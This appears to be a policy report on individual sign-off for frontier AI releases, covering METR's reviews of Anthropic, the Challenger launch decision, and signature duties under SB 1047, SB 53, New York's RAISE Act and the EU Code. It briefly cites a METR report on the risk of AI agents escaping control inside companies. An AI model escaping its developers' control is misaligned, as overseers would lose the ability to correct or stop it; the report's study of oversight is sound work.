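*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, September 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to act as a check, and that it has no power Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared building that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks that rules like those for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

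METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic is evidence that it doesn't write to please the company. It published the October review while Anthropic could still have stopped it. But in May, October and November it accepted the company's conclusion, even when it rejected the argument. So nobody has yet seen what Anthropic's signers would do if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release. Meanwhile, a signer may come to expect that a weak argument will cause her some embarrassment but won't change the decision.

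Anthropic has other outside readers with less access. SecureBio, a research organisation that works on biological threats, reviewed the chemical and biological part of the February report. It received the unredacted text and 110 additional pages, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with the company's ratings. Its review appeared in July, five months after the report.

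The consultancy Accenture will also test models and safeguards under a partnership in which it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for this work, although it believes a pooled fund or a government should pay evaluators in the long run. Audit partners face the same difficulty because the clients they audit pay their fees.

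Other developers have given METR access on a smaller scale. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot early in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which resulted from the pilot, examined the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might escape control. Such an assessment gives a company's safety staff informed criticism, but METR did not tie it to anyone's approval of a particular release.

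### How the companies compare

The table compares the companies' procedures with the conditions under which accountability tends to improve judgment. It covers both what the companies have promised in writing and what is known of their practice. "Unclear" means that a published framework is not enough to judge by.

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
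| Final approver | Chief executive and RSO | Chief executive or delegate | Internal councils | Executive officers or delegates | Leadership team | Unclear |
| Told in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Audience's views unknown | Partly | Mostly not | Unclear | Mostly not | Mostly not | Unclear |
| Audience informed | Yes, inside and outside | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Unclear |
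| Audience wants accuracy | Outside reviewers do | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Audience legitimate | Yes, though critics dispute METR's independence | Board committee | Unclear | Board | Unclear | Unclear |
| Process reviewed | Yearly outside check, and METR | Board committee can review decisions | Unclear | Internal audit | Unclear | Unclear |

Anthropic does better in the table partly because it discloses more. Another company may question its signers hard in private without its published framework showing it. Advance notice is also the easiest condition to meet, because any standing rule provides it.

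Anthropic's yearly outside check covers only procedure, so it deserves less credit than its place in the table might suggest. The lapses that Anthropic published in October 2024, after reviewing its own first year under the policy, illustrate the problem. The company had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

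Checking the dates would have revealed the first lapse, a three-day delay in testing. The second, weak testing, takes an expert to notice and matters far more, since weak tests can hide a dangerous ability. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk. It said the three extra days had produced better tests, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. The delay may therefore have improved the evidence, and meeting the deadline would not have guaranteed strong tests. A yearly check of procedure would have rewarded the signers for punctuality. METR's reviews complement such a check by assessing whether the argument is sound.

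### Audiences whose wishes are no secret

The hardest condition to meet is that the signer doesn't know the audience's views, because at Anthropic and OpenAI the signer's boss also signs. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shares the approval with the CEO, who sets the company's strategy and has explained his views on it at length.

Amodei told Calvin that a company practising safety influences its industry far more if it is at the frontier. Mowshowitz also relays Calvin's list of complaints, which includes about $500 billion in deals for computing power and an official comment that "you can't do safety from second place". An RSO who accepts this view might think that delaying a release threatens safety as well as sales. In one experiment, people sincerely moved towards the views of those they expected to talk to, which suggests that the officer might not notice the pressure.

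Amodei's counterexamples include strong biological safeguards, the delay to Mythos, and support for a California safety law when backing it was politically risky. He argues that the safety measures that cost the company money far outweigh the decisions Calvin criticised. An RSO who remembers the delay to Mythos has good reason to think that the chief executive will sometimes accept a refusal, which may matter more than a clause in a policy.

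Investors' preferences are easier to see. Anthropic filed for a public share offering in October 2026, and its shares began trading the next month. Shareholders can now see daily how the market values the company's prospects, and a delayed model will rarely be good news for them. Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company have faced the same pressure for years. Their executives usually receive part of their pay in shares, so those who approve a model and those they answer to often want its launch to succeed. That preference is even clearer when the company has already announced a launch date.

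The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an exception because its members gain nothing from a rise in the share price, so the signers can't infer what the Trust wants from the market. But the Trust learns of an approval only after the chief executive and the RSO have given it, unless the case for the release relies heavily on competitors' risks.

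## Does a safety officer's signature work without the power to refuse?

A signature gives a safety officer little power if her company can release the model without it or have someone else sign. Her refusal may embarrass her colleagues, but it won't stop the release. The night before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, a manager at a NASA contractor refused to sign his company's recommendation to launch, and his boss signed it instead.

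### From advice to a veto

The best guide to an officer's power is what happens after she objects.

| The officer's position | What happens if she objects | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| She advises | Whoever decides can ignore her, or never ask | Others blame her for a choice she didn't make |
| Others must consult her | The release waits until someone has heard her, then can go ahead | The meeting becomes a formality |
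| She must agree | The release stops unless she changes her mind or someone overrules her | Colleagues press her or replace her |
| She decides alone | The release stops | Nobody catches her mistakes |

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group only advises, while Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must agree to each risk report. But Anthropic's procedures don't describe what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

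Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control requires someone who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time to make a difference, and who must answer for failing to do so. A person who can only warn, audit and recommend does not meet this standard.

An officer who is accountable but has no authority can easily become a scapegoat. Suppose she asks for another month of testing, the chief executive launches anyway, and criminals use the model in an attack. The board asks who was responsible for safety and finds her name on the form. If she expects this, her best protection is a long memo recording her doubts, so she has a reason to spend time writing it even if nobody will act on it.

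Authority without accountability creates a bottleneck. If an officer can block any release and never has to explain why, she faces almost no consequences for a wrong refusal. She might leave a file on her desk for three weeks or ask for test results she doesn't intend to read, and nobody could tell whether she had found a real problem. Colleagues would soon look for ways to avoid her review.

### The moral crumple zone

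*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame when a complex automated system fails, although they had little control over it. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing through the reactor. In fact, a valve had jammed open and the cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks of the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran a headline blaming it primarily on "human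 error".

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that blaming them drew attention away from the designers, managers and regulators who had shaped what the operators could see and do.

Senior signers usually have more control than a plant operator on a night shift. Carlos Abarca, the TSB executive, could have asked his supplier for an updated letter, so he doesn't fit the description well. A mid-level safety lead at an AI developer might fit it if she were signing an AI-written summary of test results for a launch date that other people chose and she could not delay. If the model then caused harm, the company could dismiss her, announce that it had dealt with the problem and leave its release process unchanged.

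### Security chiefs and the SolarWinds case

Corporate security chiefs, like AI safety officers, answer for a danger that also depends on other people's budgets, products and deadlines. In October 2023 the SEC, the US stock market regulator, sued the software company SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, over their statements about the company's security before and after a major hack. According to Bloomberg Government's *SEC to Drop Controversial SolarWinds Cyberattack Lawsuit*, the agency had never before sued a computer security executive over a cybersecurity issue.

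A judge dismissed much of the case in July 2024, including some of the claims against Brown. The remaining dispute centred on a security statement the company had published for its customers. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* that Brown had not drafted the statement. The two sides reached a provisional settlement in July 2025.

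On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the whole case and gave up the right to bring the same charges again, according to its announcement, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025). It said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. Brown had been a defendant for two years, and other security chiefs still don't know how a trial would have ended.

American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders had feared the SEC's approach would turn honest internal risk assessments into evidence against the people who wrote them. Security chiefs might then stop writing down weaknesses. SolarWinds said in The Record's *SEC voluntarily dismisses SolarWinds lawsuit* that it hoped the outcome would ease the concerns many security chiefs had voiced. These predictions come from people who would benefit from less liability,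 and they don't show that anyone wrote less.

The fear is still plausible, and it matters for AI because the value of a release file depends on whether staff are willing to record their doubts in it. The effect of liability probably depends on the officer's authority. If she has a veto, she can tell an impatient chief executive that she won't sign because she could end up in court. If she can't prevent the release, her main way to reduce her own risk is to be careful about what she writes down.

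### The night before the Challenger launch

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Morton Thiokol made the rocket motors, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the work. On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted about 26°F (−3°C) for Challenger's launch the next morning. On the coldest previous flight, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had leaked past some of them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) later reconstructed that night from the participants' testimony.

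In a conference call that evening, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, the vice president in charge of the company's booster work, said he couldn't recommend a launch against their advice. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection, so at that point Thiokol's refusal was a veto.

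Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, disputed the engineers' reasoning. Thiokol's staff left the call for a private discussion, which they expected to take five minutes but which took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. A senior manager then told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision without polling the engineers, and Kilminster returned to the call and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

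Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign it. According to The Commercial Dispatch, he later said that NASA needed the signature of the "responsible officer", and that he was that officer. Mulloy told the Commission that he knew of no request for McDonald to sign, and that Kilminster signed all flight readiness documents. Kilminster signed the recommendation in Utah and faxed it to NASA shortly before midnight.

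McDonald kept arguing for a delay. He told NASA's managers that he wouldn't want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight in conditions the motor wasn't qualified for. They answered that the decision was not his concern and that they would pass on his points as advice. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

### What the signature added

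McDonald was thinking about the questions he would face if the launch went wrong, as supporters of individual sign-off hope a signer will. But Kilminster signed the same page, knowing his name would be on it. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

The signature also made the engineers' objection easier to dismiss. At about five in the morning, Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard that Thiokol had raised a concern and that the matter was settled. The only document he saw was the fax approving the launch. When the Commission asked why he hadn't told more senior officials about the original advice against launching, he cited that fax, which Kilminster had signed. A refusal can warn people only if they hear about it, and four key officials, including the launch director and the head of the shuttle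 programme, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

McDonald's refusal had more effect after the accident. Twelve days later, he spoke up at a closed hearing of the Commission (KPBS, 2021). After a NASA official glossed over the engineers' opposition, McDonald told the Commission that Thiokol had advised in writing against launching below 53°F (GPB). The company demoted him to a "non-job job", according to Chapman University's *Engineer who tried to stop Challenger launch donates papers to Chapman* (2016). After pressure from Congress, it put him in charge of redesigning the joints.

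Hindsight can make the managers look more reckless than they were. Gas had also leaked past the seals on a launch at 75°F, and Boisjoly admitted that he couldn't quantify his concern. But Lund testified that the usual burden of proof had been reversed. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its motor was ready, but that night its staff were trying to prove that it would fail, which they couldn't do.

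An AI developer could weaken a veto in the same way. If an officer may refuse a model only when she can show that it is dangerous, she will have to approve most of the models she is unsure about. And if the chief executive can ask the officer's deputy to sign after she refuses, the board will see a signed form and may never learn that she objected.

### One name or many hands

People who decide as a group may each feel less responsible because they share the decision, an effect called diffusion of responsibility. Naming one person is meant to counter this. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that it stops committees from obscuring who made a decision, and that anyone who claims to control a release should be able to name the person who decided.

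A 1991 experiment on groupthink by Kroon, 't Hart and van Kreveld gives this argument some support. Groupthink is the tendency of close-knit groups to suppress doubts for the sake of agreement. Groups that expected to answer for their decisions tried harder to influence one another and chose less risky options. The effects were stronger when members expected to answer individually rather than as a group.

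Less risky choices are not necessarily better. The experiment also made every member answerable, whereas naming one signer at a company may make everyone else feel less responsible. The experiment is therefore better evidence for holding several people individually accountable than for relying on a single signer.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the opposite difficulty in 1980 as the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson still wanted to judge each official by what that person had contributed and could have known, instead of blaming whoever was at the top or spreading the blame over everyone.

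Challenger shows how much can happen before the final signature. In July 1985, after an O-ring seal had eroded, Mulloy placed a formal constraint on future launches. He waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's, and the two most senior levels of the programme didn't know about the constraint or the waivers. On 9 January 1986 Kilminster signed a certificate that the boosters were ready to fly, and it did not mention the O-rings. NASA had already accepted the problem repeatedly by the night of the conference call, when the engineers asked it to treat the problem as unacceptable.

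Rosenbacke and colleagues call a release the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. One researcher chooses the training data, for example, and another decides which evaluations to run. A signer can refuse to release the finished model, but by then refusing means abandoning months of work. She may also be answering for a weakness that someone else created and nobody recorded.

### One signer, two signers or a poll

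A company can also require several people to agree. Before a rocket launch, controllers ask the person at each station whether they are ready, and a single "no-go" puts the launch on hold. Rosenbacke and colleagues like this rule because a person who objects doesn't have to convince the others.

To see the effect of adding signers in the earlier example of danger scores, suppose a company needs approval from two or five people like the even-handed signer, who use the same threshold but make independent mistakes.

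| Rule | Harmful models released | Beneficial models withheld |
|---|---|---|
| One signer | 31% | 31% |
| Two signers must both approve | 10% | 52% |
| Any of five people can stop the release | 0.3% | 84% |

Most of this change is extra caution, but a second signer can also improve the company's judgment by adding an independent view of each model. If both signers relax their thresholds until the pair releases 31 per cent of harmful models, the same share as one signer alone, they withhold only 24 per cent of beneficial ones.

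Two signers who read the same summary will tend to make the same mistakes. If the second always copies the first, her signature reassures the company without improving the decision. Anthropic's two signers see the same draft report and criticisms, so their agreement is worth less than it would be if each had examined different evidence. A second signer may also read less carefully because she trusts the first.

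NASA also polled its contractors, but this didn't prevent the Challenger launch. McDonald testified to the Presidential Commission that before each launch an official asked every contractor aloud whether it was ready. Challenger's readiness meeting took place before anyone had raised the danger of cold weather to the seals. When Thiokol's engineers later raised it, Marshall's managers treated it as a matter for their own level and didn't pass it on.

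Even people with serious doubts may not clearly say no. McDonald testified that before Thiokol's private discussion he had never said outright that he opposed the launch, and some listeners took one of his technical remarks as support for it. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, was worried about ice on the launch pad, and its representative told NASA that the company "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Rockwell's executives thought they had advised against launching, but NASA took the statement as a reservation. The Commission found the recommendation ambiguous, though it concluded that the ice did not cause the accident.

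Similarly, if the head of biological safety at an AI developer says in a release meeting that she "can't fully rule out" a problem, the launch team may record her as having no objection.

### Who can dismiss the officer?

An officer's veto depends on whether she can use it without losing her job. Rosenbacke and colleagues test an overseer's independence by asking who can fire her and who pays her pension. They also cite NASA's rule for checking software that could kill astronauts. The checkers must be a separate team with its own managers and budget, because one kind of independence is not enough.

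Anthropic's RSO, Jared Kaplan, would not pass that test because he also helps direct the company's research. The governance section of Anthropic's policy doesn't specify who appoints the RSO, sets their pay or can dismiss them. If the chief executive can dismiss the officer, he can replace one who refuses to sign, which weakens the rule that both must agree.

A company could still have good reasons to choose someone like Kaplan. A research leader knows where the tests are weak, and colleagues will find it hard to dismiss his objections as ignorance. Losing a co-founder over a safety dispute would also be damaging and very public, so he may be safer in his job than a specialist hired to be independent. But he would sometimes have to refuse a model that his own research had made possible, and the experiments on commitment suggest that people find this difficult. The EU's code of practice for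 general-purpose AI instead separates overseeing a risk from managing it.

Even an independent overseer with strong powers may not use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who want an outside supervisor with the authority to stop a release, give the example of Switzerland's financial regulator. It had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

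### Who is left to sign?

An employee who can't stop a release can still resign. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic and accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives", as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. According to Digital Market Reports, he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when needed. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published the essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

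If the most worried employees leave, a company's decisions could become more permissive without anyone changing their mind. Suppose five people are qualified to sign, and the highest chances of catastrophe they would accept are 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 per cent. The median is 1 per cent. If the two most cautious people resign, it rises to 3 per cent.

Robinson's departure is more relevant to sign-offs than Coxon's, because the people who write safety reports influence what a signer knows. A successor might be less willing to include an awkward result, or might be just as careful. Two resignations can't show which is more likely, or whether cautious people are leaving these companies faster than others. Neither man is known to have had the power to approve or block a release.

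Staying doesn't prove someone is complacent. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, stayed after putting the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. A worried employee may reasonably think she can do more good by reading the next release file than by leaving it to someone else. Bengio's advice makes more sense for an employee whose objections never change anything, since her presence may reassure the public without making the models safer.

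A signer also has some power that isn't in any policy, because she can resign. A chief executive may hesitate to overrule an officer who could leave the next day and explain why. Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that would stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns, which makes this threat more credible. But an officer can resign only once, and the company will then choose the next person to sign.

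## What do AI laws require a named person to attest?

Neither California's nor New York's law on frontier models requires a named person to attest that a model is safe enough to release. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required a senior executive to sign a statement about each model's risks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The European Union's code of practice has developers divide responsibility for risk among several people but does not require any of them to sign off on a release. Signed statements are more common in privacy and cybersecurity rules, where they mostly cover facts and procedure.

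A law can require a company to name a person, such as a contact for the regulator. It can require the company to allocate roles, so that one executive manages a risk and another checks how well they manage it. Or it can require someone to sign a statement, with a penalty if it is false.

The content of the statement also matters. "We ran the biology test on 3 March" is a fact an investigator can check. "We followed our safety framework" is a claim about procedure. "The remaining risk is acceptable" is a judgment on which honest experts could disagree.

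### What SB 1047 would have made an executive sign

Early versions of SB 1047 included a certification that was close to pure prediction. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an official analysis of the March version, explains that before training a large model, a developer had to consider whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility of dangerous capabilities. If it could, it had to certify this under penalty of perjury, and most of the bill's other duties then no longer applied. The developer would have had to reason from earlier models, because the new one could not be tested before it was trained.

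An April draft of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) also required a yearly certificate under penalty of perjury for models without that exemption. The chief technology officer or a more senior officer had to sign it and send it to the Frontier Model Division, an agency the bill would have created. The certificate had to describe the model's dangerous capabilities and the test results, and assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent harm even if everyone followed it.

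The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that both houses passed in August replaced the certificate with a "statement of compliance" to the state's Attorney General. An officer of the same rank still had to sign, but no longer under penalty of perjury. The statement also had to explain how the officer had checked the company's compliance, including which materials she reviewed, what testing supported the statement and which outsiders she relied on.

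Signing the bill's statement of compliance would have required a judgment about risk. The bill would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. An officer who stated that her company had complied would therefore also have been stating that the risk was reasonable.

The first statement was due within 30 days of the company releasing the model or starting to use it for anything besides training and evaluation, whichever came first. If a company began using a model internally on 1 March and released it on 1 May, the officer would have had to sign by 31 March, a month before the public could use the model. If internal use and release began on the same day, she could have signed up to 30 days afterwards. Her accountability would have been pre-decisional in both cases, because she would have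 known about the duty in advance, but her written reasoning would have existed before the release only in the first case.

The bill's main fines fell on the company, and only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A first violation could bring a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and later ones up to 30 per cent. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum first fine would have been $10 million.

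### Why the perjury clause disappeared

The perjury clause became one of the most disputed parts of the bill. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the start-up investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the industry group Chamber of Progress, noted that perjury carries up to four years in prison in California.

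The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, called the claim about jail a scare tactic. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), he explained that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake or a wrong prediction about a model would not count.

Other critics made a better argument about the content of the certificate. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* asked how a team could declare under penalty of perjury what harms its model might cause when leading researchers weren't sure. Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047* asked what it means to lie when certifying how people might misuse a model.

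Wiener was right that a sincere forecast is not perjury, but this also limits what the threat of perjury can deter. If an officer writes that she puts the risk of catastrophe below 1 per cent, she is lying only if she thought it was higher, and a prosecutor would need an email or a witness to prove that. If she writes that outside experts tested the model for two weeks when they had two days, the records can show that the statement is false, although the prosecutor must still prove that she knew.

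Perjury law can affect how an officer words her statement. California's penal code treats an unqualified statement that the speaker doesn't know to be true as equivalent to one she knows to be false, although sincere belief is a defence. An officer with a cautious lawyer would therefore write "our tests found no evidence that the model can help anyone build a weapon" instead of "the model cannot help anyone build a weapon". The first wording is more accurate, so the threat of a perjury charge has improved the statement. But the lawyer may keep adding qualifications until a reader has nothing to check.

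The legislature removed the clause in August 2024. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, said the new version imposed no new criminal liability and relied on existing law about false documents sent to public agencies. Fortune (2024) described the change as replacing a criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one, and reported Wiener as saying that the amendments addressed many of the industry's concerns.

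Companies also had concerns about other kinds of enforcement. After the amendments, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it still objected to, among other things, the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred.

Brookings thought that losing the perjury clause might make little difference, since prosecutors rarely charge perjury and convictions are rarer still. That is a good reason to expect few signers to be punished, but the prospect of prison evidently frightened opponents, and fear can influence a signer's behaviour even if she is never prosecuted. It is unclear whether she would run more tests or hire more lawyers.

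### California's SB 53 puts the duty on the company

After the veto, California passed a different law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of its catastrophic risks. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. No individual has to sign any of these documents.

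The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices", but the company decides what they are. One developer could satisfy the requirement by giving a safety officer a veto, and another by setting up a committee.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and fines the company up to $1 million per violation. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added an exception for statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The law's strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of any such company's yearly revenue.

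The exception covers only statements that are both sincere and reasonable. Suppose a company announces that its safeguards stop nearly all dangerous requests, and the person who wrote the announcement believed it but never asked for the test results. She hasn't committed perjury, because she believed what she wrote. But the company may still have broken SB 53, because it is hard to defend making such a claim without checking it as reasonable. In this respect, the company's unsigned statement has to meet a higher standard than an executive's sworn one.

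### New York removed its responsible executives

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally came closer to making a named person responsible for safety. The text enacted in December 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required each large developer's safety protocol to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". The designated people did not have to sign anything, and the company was liable for the fines, which were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

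That version never took effect. On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed changes she had agreed with the legislature. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), they brought the Act into line with California's law. The changes, set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the whole earlier text. The new text has no clause on senior personnel, requires only "internal governance practices", and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

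The company must name three contacts, rather than responsible executives, in a disclosure statement that it renews at least every two years. The first contact receives the government's questions. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed but will keep the contacts' details private. Failing to file or to correct false information can cost the company $1,000 a day.

Naming a contact gives a regulator someone to call about a worrying new model, which is useful in an emergency, but it doesn't make that person accountable for the decision to release it. The contact may be a lawyer who had no part in that decision.

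The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS) will administer it. Spangler reported in September that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened its registration portal on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

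The office could still bring back some form of signature. It decides the form and content of the disclosure statement, and it can adopt rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting requirements. New York already requires sworn registrations from companies that collect mortgage payments. Under *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 3 § 109.3*, an executive must affirm under penalty of perjury that she has reviewed the application and that it contains no untrue statement of a material fact. A similar affirmation on the AI disclosure statement would make someone vouch for the company's address and list of owners, but not for its models.

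New York politicians are also discussing a second law. *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes a proposal for independent audits by state-licensed auditors. SB 1047 had a comparable provision, under which a lead auditor would have signed each yearly audit report. The report would have had to assess whether the developer had given the senior staff responsible for compliance enough authority to do their job, which the executive's own statement did not have to cover.

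### A form that lets the signer say no

The New York Department of Financial Services has long required a different kind of signature under its cybersecurity rule, which covers banks, insurers and other financial companies. A company's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must sign a filing each year stating whether the company followed the rule. The latest amendment to the rule took effect on 1 November 2023.

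Big I New York's guide for insurance agents, *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*, explains that the amendment replaced a single form, on which companies stated that they had complied, with a choice of two. Whichever form a company files is due by 15 April and covers the previous calendar year. The first certifies that the company "materially complied", based on records that support this conclusion. The second acknowledges that it did not comply, and the signers must identify what went wrong and when the company will fix it.

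When the rule provided only one form, a security chief who doubted the claim on it had to sign anyway or leave her company without a filing. The amended rule adds a second form for companies that can't say everything is fine, so she can ask her chief executive which one the evidence supports. That conversation may be unpleasant, but he has a reason to listen because he must sign the same form.

In 2021 the department fined the broker National Securities Corporation $3 million, partly for falsely certifying its compliance when it lacked some of the required login protections. Because the company paid the fine, this is stronger evidence that certificates help regulators build cases than that signers face personal consequences.

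The department might not copy this rule for AI. Investigators can check whether a bank's employees need a second password, but they have no comparable test for whether a developer has reduced the risk of a catastrophe to an acceptable level. A yearly filing would also suit AI releases poorly, since a company may release several models between filings.

### Dividing the work in Europe

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Commitment 8 lists four responsibilities within the company, and a developer can be confident of meeting the commitment if it assigns them as follows.

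- Oversight of how the company manages severe risks goes to a committee of the board or another independent body.
- Ownership of the risks goes to executives who also run the activities that create them, such as the head of research or the head of product.
- Support and monitoring goes to another executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also be responsible for research or product development.
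- Assurance, which means checking that the whole system works, goes to someone such as the head of internal audit, with help from outsiders where appropriate.

Under this arrangement, Anthropic's RSO, Jared Kaplan, could own the risks, but someone else would have to monitor them because he also helps direct research. The monitor would then not have to criticise her own product, although she may still report to a chief executive who wants to launch it. A company can also satisfy the arrangement on paper by appointing a chief risk officer whom nobody consults.

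Commitment 8 does not require any of the four to sign a statement about a release. But another part of the Code requires the developer to send the EU's AI Office a report before putting a model on the market. The report must justify the conclusion that the risks are acceptable, explain how the developer made the decision, and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This gives a specialised audience a judgment about risk, but the judgment comes from the company rather than a named person.

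The last requirement is particularly useful because a developer that argues its models are safe because of what they can't yet do, as METR thought Anthropic did in July, would have to write that down. This would make it harder to reuse the argument six months later.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The company pays the fine, which is for breaking the AI Act rather than the Code. OpenAI assigns legal compliance to corporate entities, which is consistent with these laws because nearly all of their penalties fall on companies.

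### Swearing to an assessment two years later

California's privacy regulations require executives to sign statements under penalty of perjury. Since January 2026, the regulations have required many businesses to assess the risks of certain uses of personal data, such as selling it or using it to train some systems that make important decisions about people. They show how the state handles a sworn statement about risk, although they were not written for frontier models.

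The regulations separate approving an assessment from swearing to it. A business must complete the assessment before it starts a new use of data. Someone with the authority to take part in the decision must review and approve the assessment, though not under oath, and the business must record that person's name.

A member of the executive team who is directly responsible for the assessments must later tell the state's privacy agency how many the business carried out, and declare under penalty of perjury that the information is correct. For assessments from 2026 and 2027, the deadline is 1 April 2028. An executive might therefore attest in spring 2028 to an assessment from January 2026, more than two years after the business began using the data.

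The person who signs swears that the assessment took place, not that its conclusion was right. This is fair to her because she can find out whether the assessment exists, but it attaches the most serious penalty to the easiest question. The colleague who weighed the risks in January 2026 has sworn to nothing, despite having had more influence over what happened to people's data.

### Which demands should make someone think?

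The table sets out what each of these rules requires of individuals.

| Rule | Who is named | What that person attests | When, and to whom | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 draft | Chief technology officer or above | Facts, compliance and remaining risk | Yearly, to a new state agency | Perjury |
| SB 1047, final bill (vetoed) | Chief technology officer or above | The same, and how the officer checked | Within 30 days of first use or release, then yearly, to the Attorney General | Existing law on false filings, and fines on the company after harm |
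| SB 53 | Nobody | Nothing | The company publishes its risk summary by the time of release | Up to $1 million per violation, on the company |
| RAISE Act | Three contacts | Nothing | At least every two years, to the DFS | $1,000 a day for missing or false filings, on the company |
| New York cybersecurity rule | Top executive and security chief | Compliance, or the lack of it | By 15 April each year, to the DFS | Fines, mainly on the company |
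| EU Code, Commitment 8 | Holders of four roles | Nothing | The company reports to the AI Office before release | Fines on the company under the AI Act |
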